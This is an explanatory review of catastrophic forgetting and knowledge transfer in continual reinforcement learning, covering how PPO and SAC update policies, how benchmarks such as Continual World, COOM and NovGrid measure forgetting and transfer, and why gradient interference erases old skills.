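# Catastrophic forgetting and knowledge transfer in continual reinforcement learning after the environment changes

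## How PPO and SAC learn, and what counts as a change in the environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In most research, the agent learns in one fixed environment, and training ends once it performs well there. Continual reinforcement learning is harder because the environment changes while the agent is still learning. A simulated robot that has learned to walk on dry ground and then practises on ice may walk badly when it returns to dry ground. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The earlier practice on dry ground may also speed up or slow down learning on ice, an effect called transfer. Both effects can occur in small networks that control simulated robots and in large language models that developers train further by reinforcement learning.

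How much an agent forgets or transfers may depend on which data it learns from. An on-policy algorithm, such as the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), learns only from data that its current policy (its present way of choosing actions) has just produced. An off-policy algorithm also learns from data that other or earlier policies produced. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is the usual off-policy counterpart to PPO.

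### The common vocabulary

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) bases its survey of the field on this model. If the agent receives only partial readings of the state, such as a camera image, the model also needs a function that maps states to observations.

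A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with distant rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value function $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy, and the action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$. PPO and SAC both train neural networks to serve as an actor, which represents the policy, and a critic, which estimates value.

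One more quantity comes up constantly. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is zero when they are identical. It is not symmetric, so the order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. When applied to a policy's action probabilities before and after an update and averaged over states, it measures how much the agent's behaviour has changed.

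### How PPO updates the policy

PPO makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely when it turns out worse. Older policy-gradient methods do this too, but they take only one gradient step on each batch of data before collecting a new one. Taking many steps on the same batch would save data, but with the standard policy-gradient objective it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to prevent this.

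A round of PPO begins with the current policy, whose weights are $\theta_{\text{old}}$, acting for $T$ time steps in each of $N$ parallel copies of the environment. The algorithm then estimates an advantage for every action in the resulting batch, meaning how much better things went than the critic predicted. The building block is the critic's error over a single step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

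and the advantage estimate adds up these errors over the following steps with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the estimate relies almost entirely on the critic, and at 1 it uses all the rewards up to the end of the collected segment.

Next come several passes over the batch, in small random portions, with a gradient step on each portion. These steps push up the clipped objective:

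$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the batch, and $\theta$ denotes the weights being adjusted. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's current likelihood divided by its likelihood when the agent took it, so it starts at 1. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, typically 0.2.

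Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the action did well. The objective rises until the new policy's probability reaches 0.6, then stays flat. If the action did badly, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.4, then stays flat. Taking the minimum of the two terms matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If a bad action has become more likely, the unclipped term applies and the gradient update lowers the action's probability.

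Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict returns by reducing its squared error on the same batch. At the end of the round, $\theta$ becomes the new $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and PPO discards the batch because samples from an outdated policy may be a poor guide to improving the current one (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

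Clipping makes a large difference. Schulman and colleagues ran each variant of the method three times on each of seven simulated robot tasks, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit on the update. The second average was negative because the policy ended up much worse than random on one task. Penalizing the KL divergence between the old and new policies instead of clipping gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74.

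PPO's clip discourages the actor from moving away from the previous round's policy, but this reference policy changes every round. The objective doesn't include the policy that mastered an earlier task, so many small steps can take the actor as far from that policy as the new rewards push it. After the environment changes, each new batch of data comes only from the new environment.

### How SAC updates the policy

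SAC was developed because on-policy algorithms need new samples for nearly every update, which is a major drawback on a real robot. The first paper on the algorithm, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), combined an actor and a critic with the reuse of old data and a reward for randomness. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) then simplified the algorithm into the version now in common use.

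SAC rewards randomness through entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It maximizes the sum of rewards plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy in each state the agent visits. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of entropy relative to reward, and SAC tunes it during training to keep the average entropy at or above a target. The entropy bonus keeps the agent exploring and stops it from committing to one action when several look equally good.

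After each action, SAC stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer as a transition $(s, a, r, s')$. The buffer is usually a first-in-first-out queue, so once it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest. For each update, SAC draws a random batch from the whole buffer. Nolle and colleagues used a buffer of 1 million transitions and changed the task every 500,000 steps. At step 1 million, half of a typical batch therefore came from the first task and half from the second. By step 1.5 million, the buffer no longer held any transitions from the first task, which directly affects when SAC forgets.

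With a batch in hand, SAC first updates two critics, $Q_{\theta_1}$ and $Q_{\theta_2}$. Each moves its estimate $Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)$ toward the same target:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi_\phi(a'|s')\Big), \qquad a'\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot|s')$$

The target adds the stored reward to the discounted value of what comes next. The critics estimate that value themselves, which is called bootstrapping. The term $-\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a'|s')$ is the entropy bonus, and $\phi$ denotes the actor's weights. The bars over $\theta_i$ mark slow-moving copies of the critics, made from running averages of their recent weights, which keep the target from shifting with every fluctuation. Taking the smaller of two estimates counters a single critic's tendency to overestimate. Haarnoja and colleagues found that one critic was enough even for a simulated humanoid with 21 action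 dimensions, but two sped up training considerably.

The actor comes next. SAC adjusts $\phi$ to reduce

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a|s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)\Big],$$

where the states come from the buffer and the actions from the current policy. Put plainly, the actor shifts toward actions that the critics rate highly, while staying as random as the temperature asks. The gradient runs through the critics themselves, so the actor gets all its information about reward from them. In PPO, by contrast, the rewards of the latest batch enter the actor's update through the advantages. An error in SAC's critics passes straight into its behaviour.

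SAC can use old data, while PPO cannot, because SAC samples the next action $a'$ from the current policy at each update. The buffer supplies only records of the reward and next state that the environment returned for a given state and action. These records stay accurate however much the policy has changed since, but not if the environment has changed, and the basic algorithm cannot tell valid records from outdated ones.

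In an experiment by Haarnoja and colleagues, SAC took 3 hours to learn to turn a valve with a three-fingered robot hand, given the valve's position as input. In earlier work, PPO had taken 7.4 hours to learn the same task.

### What can change

Khetarpal and colleagues give the most general definition of continual reinforcement learning, in which every part of the decision process may depend on time: the transitions, rewards, states, available actions, possible observations, and the function that produces those observations. They point out that this definition is too general to be useful without further assumptions, because an agent can't learn anything consistent from an environment that changes arbitrarily. Most studies therefore divide time into periods in which the environment is a fixed MDP, and treat each period as one task. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey of Continual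 Reinforcement Learning* that usually only the rewards and transitions differ between tasks.

In robot simulators, experimenters typically alter the dynamics by changing ground friction, gravity, or body mass, so that the same push of the leg produces a different movement. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) uses small grid worlds for some of its experiments. In one, a yellow key opens a door at first, but partway through training only a blue key works. In another, entering lava at first loses the agent a point and ends the episode, but the lava later becomes harmless, so the rewards and dynamics change together.

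A change in observations alters how the world looks but not how it works. One benchmark that Pan and colleagues describe, a three-dimensional maze, varies the lighting and wall textures. The agent's body can also change. Balloch lengthens a simulated walker's thigh from 0.175 to 0.3 metres. Balloch counts everything apart from the agent's decision-making as environment, including its limbs and sensors, so in MDP terms a longer thigh is a change in dynamics.

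Some changes are harder to classify. Nolle and colleagues trained agents to park a simulated car in spaces at four angles: perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel. The car handles the same way in all four tasks, and they class the difference as a change in the state space. They had expected the tasks to be very similar, but parallel parking needed more manoeuvring than the others, and the agents struggled with it even when it was the only task they trained on. The size of a change, as it appears to the experimenter, is evidently a poor guide to how much the required behaviour differs.

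Changes also differ in how they affect the old solution. When the keys swap roles, the old policy fails at the door. The old detour still reaches the goal after the lava cools, but a shorter route now exists, and only some of the exploration methods that Balloch tested found it.

Changes also differ in their timing. The swap of keys is sudden. Wear and tear gradually alters a robot's mass or the way it moves, and *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) cites it as a reason for robots to keep learning. Khetarpal and colleagues formalize gradual change by requiring that no component change by more than a constant times $|t-t'|$ between times $t$ and $t'$. Their example of recurring change is a taxi-driving agent that meets the morning rush, the lunchtime traffic and the evening rush every day. They also separate changes that happen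 whatever the agent does, such as a change in the weather, from changes that its own actions cause. Wear from heavy use would be in the second group.

Finally, some experiments give the agent a label that identifies the current task. In others, such as Balloch's grid worlds, the agent has to detect the change from its rewards and observations. Khetarpal and colleagues show that an unannounced change is mathematically equivalent to a fixed environment with a hidden variable. If the rewards and transitions depend on time, one can treat time as a part of the state that the agent cannot see, and the enlarged environment no longer changes. A task label makes the problem easier because it reveals the part of that variable that matters. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt without changing their weights, Run and Ding (2026) warn that success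 with clearly announced changes mainly shows that an agent can use the announcement.

*Continual Learning* (2023) notes that an agent reaches new parts of the environment as its policy improves, so its data shift even when the environment does not change. Every reinforcement learner faces this problem, including PPO and SAC, so this kind of shift does not count here as a change in the environment.

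### Keeping the old skill and acquiring the new one

Pan and colleagues say a continual learner should forget as little as possible of its earlier tasks and use what it learned from them to master new ones faster. Researchers call the first ability stability and the second plasticity. The two conflict because a network has to change its weights to learn, but changing them freely erases what it learned before. The problem also includes limits on memory and computing power, since without them an agent could store all its data and train a separate network for every task.

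Not every definition makes both demands. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the best agents never stop learning. It starts from a set of fixed policies, such as all the policies a network can represent with different weights. After each new experience, a learning rule such as gradient descent picks a policy from this set. Some agents eventually settle on one policy, and others keep switching forever. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever settles.

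Abel and colleagues give the example of an environment that switches at random among ten MDPs, with a probability of 0.001 at each step, so that each spell lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent gets no signal when a switch happens. They compared two versions of Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and moves each entry a fraction of the way toward its latest target. The first version held that fraction at 0.1, and the second let it shrink to zero. Over 250 runs, the first version earned more reward because it kept learning.

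That result does not depend on remembering. With a fraction of 0.1, each update keeps nine tenths of the old entry, so less than a tenth of the original estimate is left after 22 updates. The agent overwrites what it learned about one MDP while it learns the next, but it still meets the definition of a continual learner.

Whether a problem counts as continual under this definition depends on the set of policies one starts from, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge. If the set contains a policy that already does as well as any agent can, perhaps by inferring the active MDP from recent events, the best agent can settle on it, and the same environment no longer poses a continual problem. Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of set is less arbitrary than it looks, because the hardware and network available to the designer largely determine it. *Position* (2026), which argues that agents should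 go on learning after deployment, also observes this dependence and extends the point to the choice of learning rule.

Whether forgetting is a failure depends on whether the old situation will return. Khetarpal and colleagues mention a person who learned tennis when young and plays it badly decades later for lack of practice, and they doubt that a good continual learner must stay good at everything it ever did. They argue that an agent that maximizes its future return should give weight to past situations in proportion to how likely they are to come back. The taxi agent will face the morning rush again tomorrow and will lose money if it has forgotten how to handle it. A walker whose thigh never shrinks back has little use for its old gait, except as a starting point for learning the new one. Run and Ding similarly note that an agent that uses only recent experience can do very well when change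 runs in one direction, but recovers slowly when an old situation returns.

The way experimenters score an agent in effect assumes either that earlier tasks won't return or that any of them may. Pan and colleagues use the term "lifelong adaptation" for studies that test the agent only on new tasks, where forgetting doesn't lower the score unless it slows later learning. In the other settings they describe, the agent must still perform every task in the sequence at the end.

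## How forgetting and transfer are measured

To test whether an agent has kept an old skill, experimenters have to put the agent back in the old environment and score it there. Most use some version of a scheme that *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed for image classifiers.

### A table of scores

Suppose an agent learns $N$ tasks one after another. After each task, experimenters test the agent on all $N$ tasks, including those it has not met yet. $R(i,j)$ is the agent's performance on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured performance by classification accuracy, while reinforcement learning studies usually use the success rate or the average return. The baseline $b(j)$ is the untrained network's score on task $j$.

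Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| After task 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After task 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After task 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score right after the agent learned it:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big(R(N,i) - R(i,i)\big)$$

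In the example, task 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and task 2 from 0.8 to 0.6, so backward transfer is the average of −0.7 and −0.2, or −0.45. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer compares the score on each task just before the agent starts training on it with the untrained network's score:

$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\big(R(i-1,i) - b(i)\big)$$

Before practising each task, the agent scores 0.3 on task 2 and 0.2 on task 3, while the untrained network scores 0.1 and 0. The difference is 0.2 on both tasks, so forward transfer is 0.2.

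Backward transfer leaves out everything that happens between the end of a task and the end of the sequence. The formula doesn't use the 0.4 in the example, which shows that task 2 caused most of the forgetting of task 1. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021), a collection of continual learning benchmarks, keeps this information by comparing the score after each later task with the best score the agent had reached at the end of any earlier task. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents cook together, adds up the drops in score over time.

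The order of the indices also varies, so readers comparing papers have to check it. Powers and colleagues put the tested task first and the training task second, as does *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026). Nolle and colleagues copy the formulas of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato but reverse the indices in their written definition. Taken literally, their formula for backward transfer would subtract a score on one task from a score on another, although they interpret the result as forgetting in the usual sense.

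### Forward transfer as faster learning

Earlier training may help an agent learn a new task much faster even if the agent can't do the task at first. The formula above does not capture this benefit. It is also unsuitable for networks that get a new output layer for each task, since that layer is still random during the test. Powers and colleagues nevertheless chose a score of this kind to save computing time, because measuring learning speed requires training a second agent from scratch on each task, which roughly doubles the computation.

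Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, accept that cost. They record the success rate throughout training on a task and take its average, which equals the area under the learning curve (AUC) when the training period has length 1. Then they do the same for an agent that starts from scratch:

$$\mathrm{FT}_i = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_i - \mathrm{AUC}_i^{\text{scratch}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}_i^{\text{scratch}}}$$

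If the experienced agent averages 0.7 and the beginner 0.5, forward transfer is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Earlier learning closed 40% of the gap between the beginner's average and perfect success from the first step. The same score could come from higher initial success, faster learning or higher final success.

Forward transfer on this scale can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit, because the lowest possible score keeps falling as the beginner's average approaches 1. An agent that never succeeds has an AUC of 0, which gives a score of −1 if the beginner averages 0.5 and −9 if the beginner averages 0.9. Wołczyk and colleagues had to avoid tasks so easy that the formula would divide by zero.

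In their results, one method scored −2.92 on a pushing task and −0.24 on placing an object on a shelf, and it got the same two scores when the tasks were repeated. It probably learned nothing on either task. If so, the scores reflect only a beginner's average performance, which is about 0.74 on pushing and 0.19 on the shelf task. The same total failure lowers the score twelve times as much on pushing, the easier task, so a few easy tasks can dominate an average over the whole sequence. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) replaces the 1 in the formula with the largest area among the training curves, so its scores are on a different scale.

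Small positive values should also be interpreted with caution. Wołczyk and colleagues include the first task in their average, although no earlier learning can affect it. Sequential fine-tuning, which trains the same network on each task in turn without any protection against forgetting, still scored 0.13 on that task (90% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20), so something other than transfer must have caused the difference.

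For forgetting, Wołczyk and colleagues subtract the success rate at the end of the whole sequence from the success rate at the end of the task's own training:

$$F_i = R(i,i) - R(N,i)$$

This forgetting measure is backward transfer with the sign reversed, so positive values are bad. Wołczyk and colleagues also divide by $N$, counting the last task, on which forgetting is always zero, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide by $N-1$. This makes little difference with twenty tasks, but with only two, a drop of 0.8 on the first task gives a forgetting of 0.4 and a backward transfer of −0.8.

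Wołczyk and colleagues also report what they call backward transfer, but they count only improvements and set every loss to zero. Sequential fine-tuning scored 0.00 on this measure even though its forgetting score was 0.73. Pan and colleagues note that many later benchmarks report the same kinds of statistics as Continual World, so readers can easily overlook this difference in meaning.

### When little forgetting means little learning

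An agent can have a low forgetting score because it never learned the old task well. Suppose agent A reaches a success rate of 0.9 on the old task and agent B reaches only 0.3, and both fall to 0.2 after learning a new task. A's forgetting score is 0.7 and B's is 0.1, so B looks better by this measure even though both agents end up equally bad at the old task.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* divides the loss by the original score, which narrows the difference between A and B but doesn't remove it. By this measure, A has lost 78% of its performance and B has lost 33%.

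An agent can have a low forgetting score because it learned little in the first place. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on the video game Doom, has a sequence of eight tasks and a harder version of each. Sequential fine-tuning had a forgetting score of 0.48 on the regular sequence and only 0.10 on the hard one, where its average performance was 0.02, so it had almost nothing to forget. In Continual World, the method that scored −2.92 on the pushing task had a forgetting score of 0.00 on that task. Powers and colleagues likewise warn that their forgetting and transfer scores mean less on household tasks where all their agents earned low returns.

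The remedy is to report $R(i,i)$, the performance on task $i$ right after training on it, beside the final score. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the mean of these accuracies together with the mean accuracy at the end of the sequence. The final average also doesn't show how success is spread across tasks. Sequential fine-tuning ended Continual World with an average success rate of 0.05, which could mean that the agent solved one task in twenty perfectly and failed the rest, or that it succeeded occasionally on every task.

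Returns in different tasks may also be in different units, such as enemies shot or seconds survived, and a raw average would give more weight to tasks with larger returns. *ARROW* (2026) therefore rescales the scores before calculating forgetting, with 0 for random behaviour and 1 for an agent trained only on that task. Powers and colleagues divide returns by the highest return the agent reached on the task during the run and multiply by 10, so a forgetting score of 5 in their results can't be compared with one from Continual World. This scaling also hides how well the agent learned the task, because it measures the agent's losses relative to its own best return.

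### Measuring a single sudden change

If the environment changes once and never changes back, the score on the old task may not matter. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, a set of changeable grid worlds that includes the swapped keys described earlier, test the agent only in the world it currently faces. They follow its learning curve through the change and take four measurements:

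- Resilience is the agent's score right after the change, before it has adapted, minus the score of a random agent in the changed world.
- One-shot performance is the score after a single episode in the changed world.
- Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps the agent needs until its performance settles again.
- Asymptotic performance is the level at which it settles, again relative to a random agent.

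Balloch and colleagues introduce resilience as a measure of the drop in performance, but its formula omits the agent's performance before the change. Two agents with the same score just after the change have the same resilience, even if one fell from 0.9 and the other from 0.3. The drop itself is the score just before the change minus the score just after it.

Their baseline experiment used PPO in a 6×6 grid with two keys and one door. The agent trained for 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes, before the door was changed to open with the other key. Performance then dropped sharply, to a resilience of 0.0531. A random agent earned nothing in this world, so that number is also the agent's reward. After one episode and one update, the agent scored 0.22. It settled after about 300,000 steps at a reward of about 0.8, lower than before the change.

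Balloch and colleagues conclude that PPO adapts poorly with further training alone. The experiment doesn't show whether the earlier training helped or hurt, because that would require a comparison with a second agent that learned the new arrangement from scratch. It also doesn't show whether the agent forgot the old arrangement, because the agent never got another chance to use the old key.

Resilience is also harder to interpret when a change makes the task easier. If lava becomes harmless, for example, a random agent may reach the goal more often, which lowers resilience even though the trained agent performs no worse.

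### What the main benchmarks vary and leave out

In Continual World, a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, such as hammering, closing a faucet, pulling a stick and closing a window. The full sequence runs through all ten twice, with 1 million steps per task. The objects and rewards change between tasks, but the arm, its controls and the format of the observations stay the same. Each observation consists of 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal. An attempt succeeds if the object ends up close enough to its goal, which makes the scores comparable across tasks.

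Wołczyk and colleagues measured the forward transfer between every pair of tasks, then used the results to choose and order tasks so that some would help each other much more than others. They also calculated a target of 0.46 for the full sequence, which is the average forward transfer an agent would reach if each task benefited as much as it does from its single most helpful predecessor. An agent that combined lessons from several tasks could exceed this target.

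The benchmark has no camera images and no gradual changes, and the agent always knows when a new task begins. Every experiment uses SAC, which Wołczyk and colleagues list as a limitation because methods may end up tailored to that algorithm. Because SAC is off-policy, their results also can't show whether on-policy learning forgets more or less.

COOM also uses SAC, but its agent receives first-person images of the game. It trains for 200,000 steps on each task. In one group of sequences, the goal is always to find and shoot enemies, while the wall textures, the enemies' appearance, the obstacles and the agent's view height vary. In another group, the goals also change, and some conflict, such as hunting enemies in one task and hiding from them in another. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of a new appearance from that of a new goal. All the changes are still sudden, and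 the agent still receives the identity of the current task.

*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) presents AgarCL, a version of the online game Agar.io, in which the player controls a cell that grows by absorbing food pellets and smaller cells. AgarCL has no sequence of tasks, but conditions change as the cell grows. The cell moves more slowly and its field of view widens, so the same action has different effects and the same object looks different. It can also eat opponents that used to be larger than it. If another cell eats the agent, the agent starts again small, but the rest of the world does not reset and the opponent keeps the mass it gained.

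In AgarCL, the rules stay fixed while the agent's situation changes, largely because of its own actions. In Continual World and COOM, the experimenters impose every change. Because AgarCL has no separate tasks, the table $R(i,j)$ can't be filled in. Mohamed and colleagues instead test whether an agent that stops learning falls behind. PPO, SAC and a third standard algorithm all failed to learn the full game, so the researchers used an easier version with more food. They froze PPO's policy after 32 million and 48 million steps and let it keep playing. The frozen policies did well for a while and then collapsed, but they didn't collapse in a version with four opponents instead of eight.

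This is evidence that continued learning is useful in the game, but it doesn't measure forgetting, because a frozen network can't forget. The network's policy probably failed because it met situations it had never learned to handle. To measure forgetting in AgarCL, one would have to return a learning agent to a fixed situation, such as being a small cell among large ones, and compare its score with its earlier score in that situation.

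### Clearing the buffer and revealing the task

Continual World and COOM both empty SAC's replay buffer when a new task begins. SAC then trains only on data from the new task, much as PPO does, although it still reuses each transition many times. The two benchmarks' forgetting scores for sequential fine-tuning therefore measure how quickly the network loses a skill without further training on old data. Nolle and colleagues did not clear the buffer, so SAC could also train on old transitions still in it, and their forgetting results for SAC are not directly comparable.

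Clearing the buffer also lowers forward transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on a task and then on the same task again, as if it were new. Transfer averaged only 0.38 over the ten tasks, although one would expect it to be nearly perfect. Keeping the buffer raised the average to 0.58, and raised transfer on the pushing task from about zero to 0.64. Transfer was low partly because SAC starts each task in this benchmark with 10,000 random actions, which fill the empty buffer with poor data. Leaving out the random actions raised the average to 0.61. A low transfer score in Continual World may therefore reflect how the benchmark restarts SAC as well as what the network has retained. When the next task is different, however, the old data come from the wrong environment, and keeping them may not help.

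Neither benchmark's forgetting score measures forgetting in the critic. SAC uses its critic only during training, so test performance on an old task depends entirely on the actor. The critic may have forgotten the task completely without affecting the score, and this becomes visible only if the agent trains on the task again.

Telling the agent which task it faces makes forgetting less likely. Both benchmarks give the network a separate output layer, or head, for each task and switch to the right one during testing. Training on a later task doesn't change the earlier heads, so any forgetting must come from changes in the layers that all the tasks share. Some methods store a separate set of weights for every task. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such methods avoid forgetting by design if they know the task's identity. They should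 therefore have forgetting scores near zero, but it is harder to tell how well they would recognize the task without being told.

In Continual World, the 12 numbers the agent observes don't show which task the robot arm is supposed to do. Without a task label, an agent might fail an old task because it can't tell which task it has been given, even if it still knows how to do it.

Measured forgetting also depends on how the agent receives the task label. When Wołczyk and colleagues used a single shared head with the task's identity as an extra input, instead of separate heads, forgetting rose from 0.03 to 0.14 for a method that protects important weights, even though the agent had the same information. With separate heads, each of the ten tasks gets a new head when it is repeated, so the agent can't resume its old policy. The second half of the sequence therefore tests whether the shared layers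 help the agent relearn a task.

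## Why learning in the new environment erases the old skill

A neural network keeps everything it has learned in one set of weights. Training on a new task changes those weights whether or not an old skill depends on them. Sometimes a different set of weights would have worked for both tasks, but training on the new task alone didn't find it. In other cases no such set exists, because the two environments reward different actions in situations that look the same to the agent.

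### What an update for one task does to another

Suppose $L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ and $L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ measure a network's error on the old and the new task. Training on the new task moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, down the slope of the new loss:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

The old loss then changes by roughly its own slope times that movement:

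$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta') - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If it is positive, both tasks need similar weight changes, and the old loss falls even though the agent hasn't practised the old task. If it is negative, the gradients oppose each other and the old loss rises. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call these cases constructive and destructive interference.

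For a network that estimates values, they split the dot product into parts. For two states $x$ and $y$ it equals

$$\delta_x\,\delta_y\,\nabla V(x)\cdot\nabla V(y),$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the target and the current estimate. The gradients of $V$ show how far the two estimates depend on the same weights. When they overlap, the errors determine whether the overlap helps. If both estimates are too low, raising one also brings the other closer to its target. If one is too high and the other too low, correcting one makes the other worse.

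An estimator with two weights shows how this leads to forgetting. It describes each state by two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and estimates the state's value as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The old state, (1, 1), has a value of 1, and the new state, (1, 0), has a value of 0. After training on the old state, the weights are (0.5, 0.5), so the estimate is correct for the old state but too high for the new one, at 0.5.

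Training on the new state alone lowers $w_1$ but leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because $x_2$ is zero there and $w_2$ doesn't affect the estimate. The weights end at (0, 0.5), which gives the correct value for the new state but lowers the estimate for the old state from 1 to 0.5. Training on both states together would have produced the weights (0, 1), which fit both.

With a step size of 0.1, the first step in this example lowers $w_1$ to 0.45 and the old estimate to 0.95. The first-order formula predicts no increase in the old loss from this step, because the old estimate was exactly right beforehand and its gradient was zero. After that, the old estimate is too low while the new one is still too high, so the gradients oppose each other and every further step raises the old loss. A well-learned skill also starts close to a minimum of its loss, which is why some methods for protecting weights use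 a second-order expansion instead.

Now suppose the old state is (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). The two states share no features, so their dot product is zero and training on the new state has no effect on what the agent learned about the old one. A table with a separate entry for each state works this way. But experience in one state then teaches the agent nothing about any other. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network with no interference between states cannot generalize.

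Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same effect in a small environment with two unconnected rooms, each a 20 by 20 grid. The agent should head for the bottom right in one room and the top left in the other, and it sees its position and the room number. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), an off-policy algorithm that trains only a critic and picks the action with the highest estimated value. When they moved the agent from the first room to the second a third of the way through training, its performance in the first room collapsed. A simpler Q-learning agent, with fixed features that were not shared between the rooms, kept its performance in the first room.

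### When the same observation calls for different actions

One policy could have learned both rooms, because the agent could always see which room it was in. Without the room number, the same position would require opposite moves in the two rooms, so the tasks would conflict and protecting the old weights would not help. The same kind of conflict arises in the two-weight example if both states are (1, 1) but one has a value of 1 and the other 0. No weights fit both, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is 0.5, which is wrong in both states.

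*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) studies conflicts between tasks, termed "interference". In one experiment, SAC had to hold a pendulum at +90° in one task and at −90° in the other, with the task switching every 20,000 steps. An agent with a single policy and a replay buffer shared between the tasks learned to hold the pendulum at 0°, halfway between the two targets. The agent still had its old data, but the data now contained the same states and actions with different rewards.

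A memoryless policy, which looks only at the current observation, can't be the best policy in both environments if they require different actions for the same observation. It can only compromise, by doing something in between or by choosing at random. To do better, the agent needs a cue that identifies the environment, a memory of recent events, or separate outputs and a way to choose between them.

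Kessler and colleagues tested separate output heads on five small mazes that can look alike from the starting point. A DQN agent with a single head and a buffer large enough to hold data from all five mazes had a median score of 0.01, although some runs did much better. An agent with a separate head for each maze scored 0.85 when it was told which maze it was in, and 0.59 when it had to work this out from which head best predicted its rewards. The layers below the heads could still forget. Adding a separate buffer for each maze, so that the agent could keep practising all of them, raised the score to 0.99.

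An agent with memory can learn without being told which task it is in. In *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Caccia, Mueller and colleagues have the agent infer the hidden task from its recent observations, actions and rewards. Their example is a robot that grasps a door handle and then has to pull in one task and push in another. They combined SAC and replay with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. On two sequences of robot-arm tasks, this agent did better than agents that received the task label.

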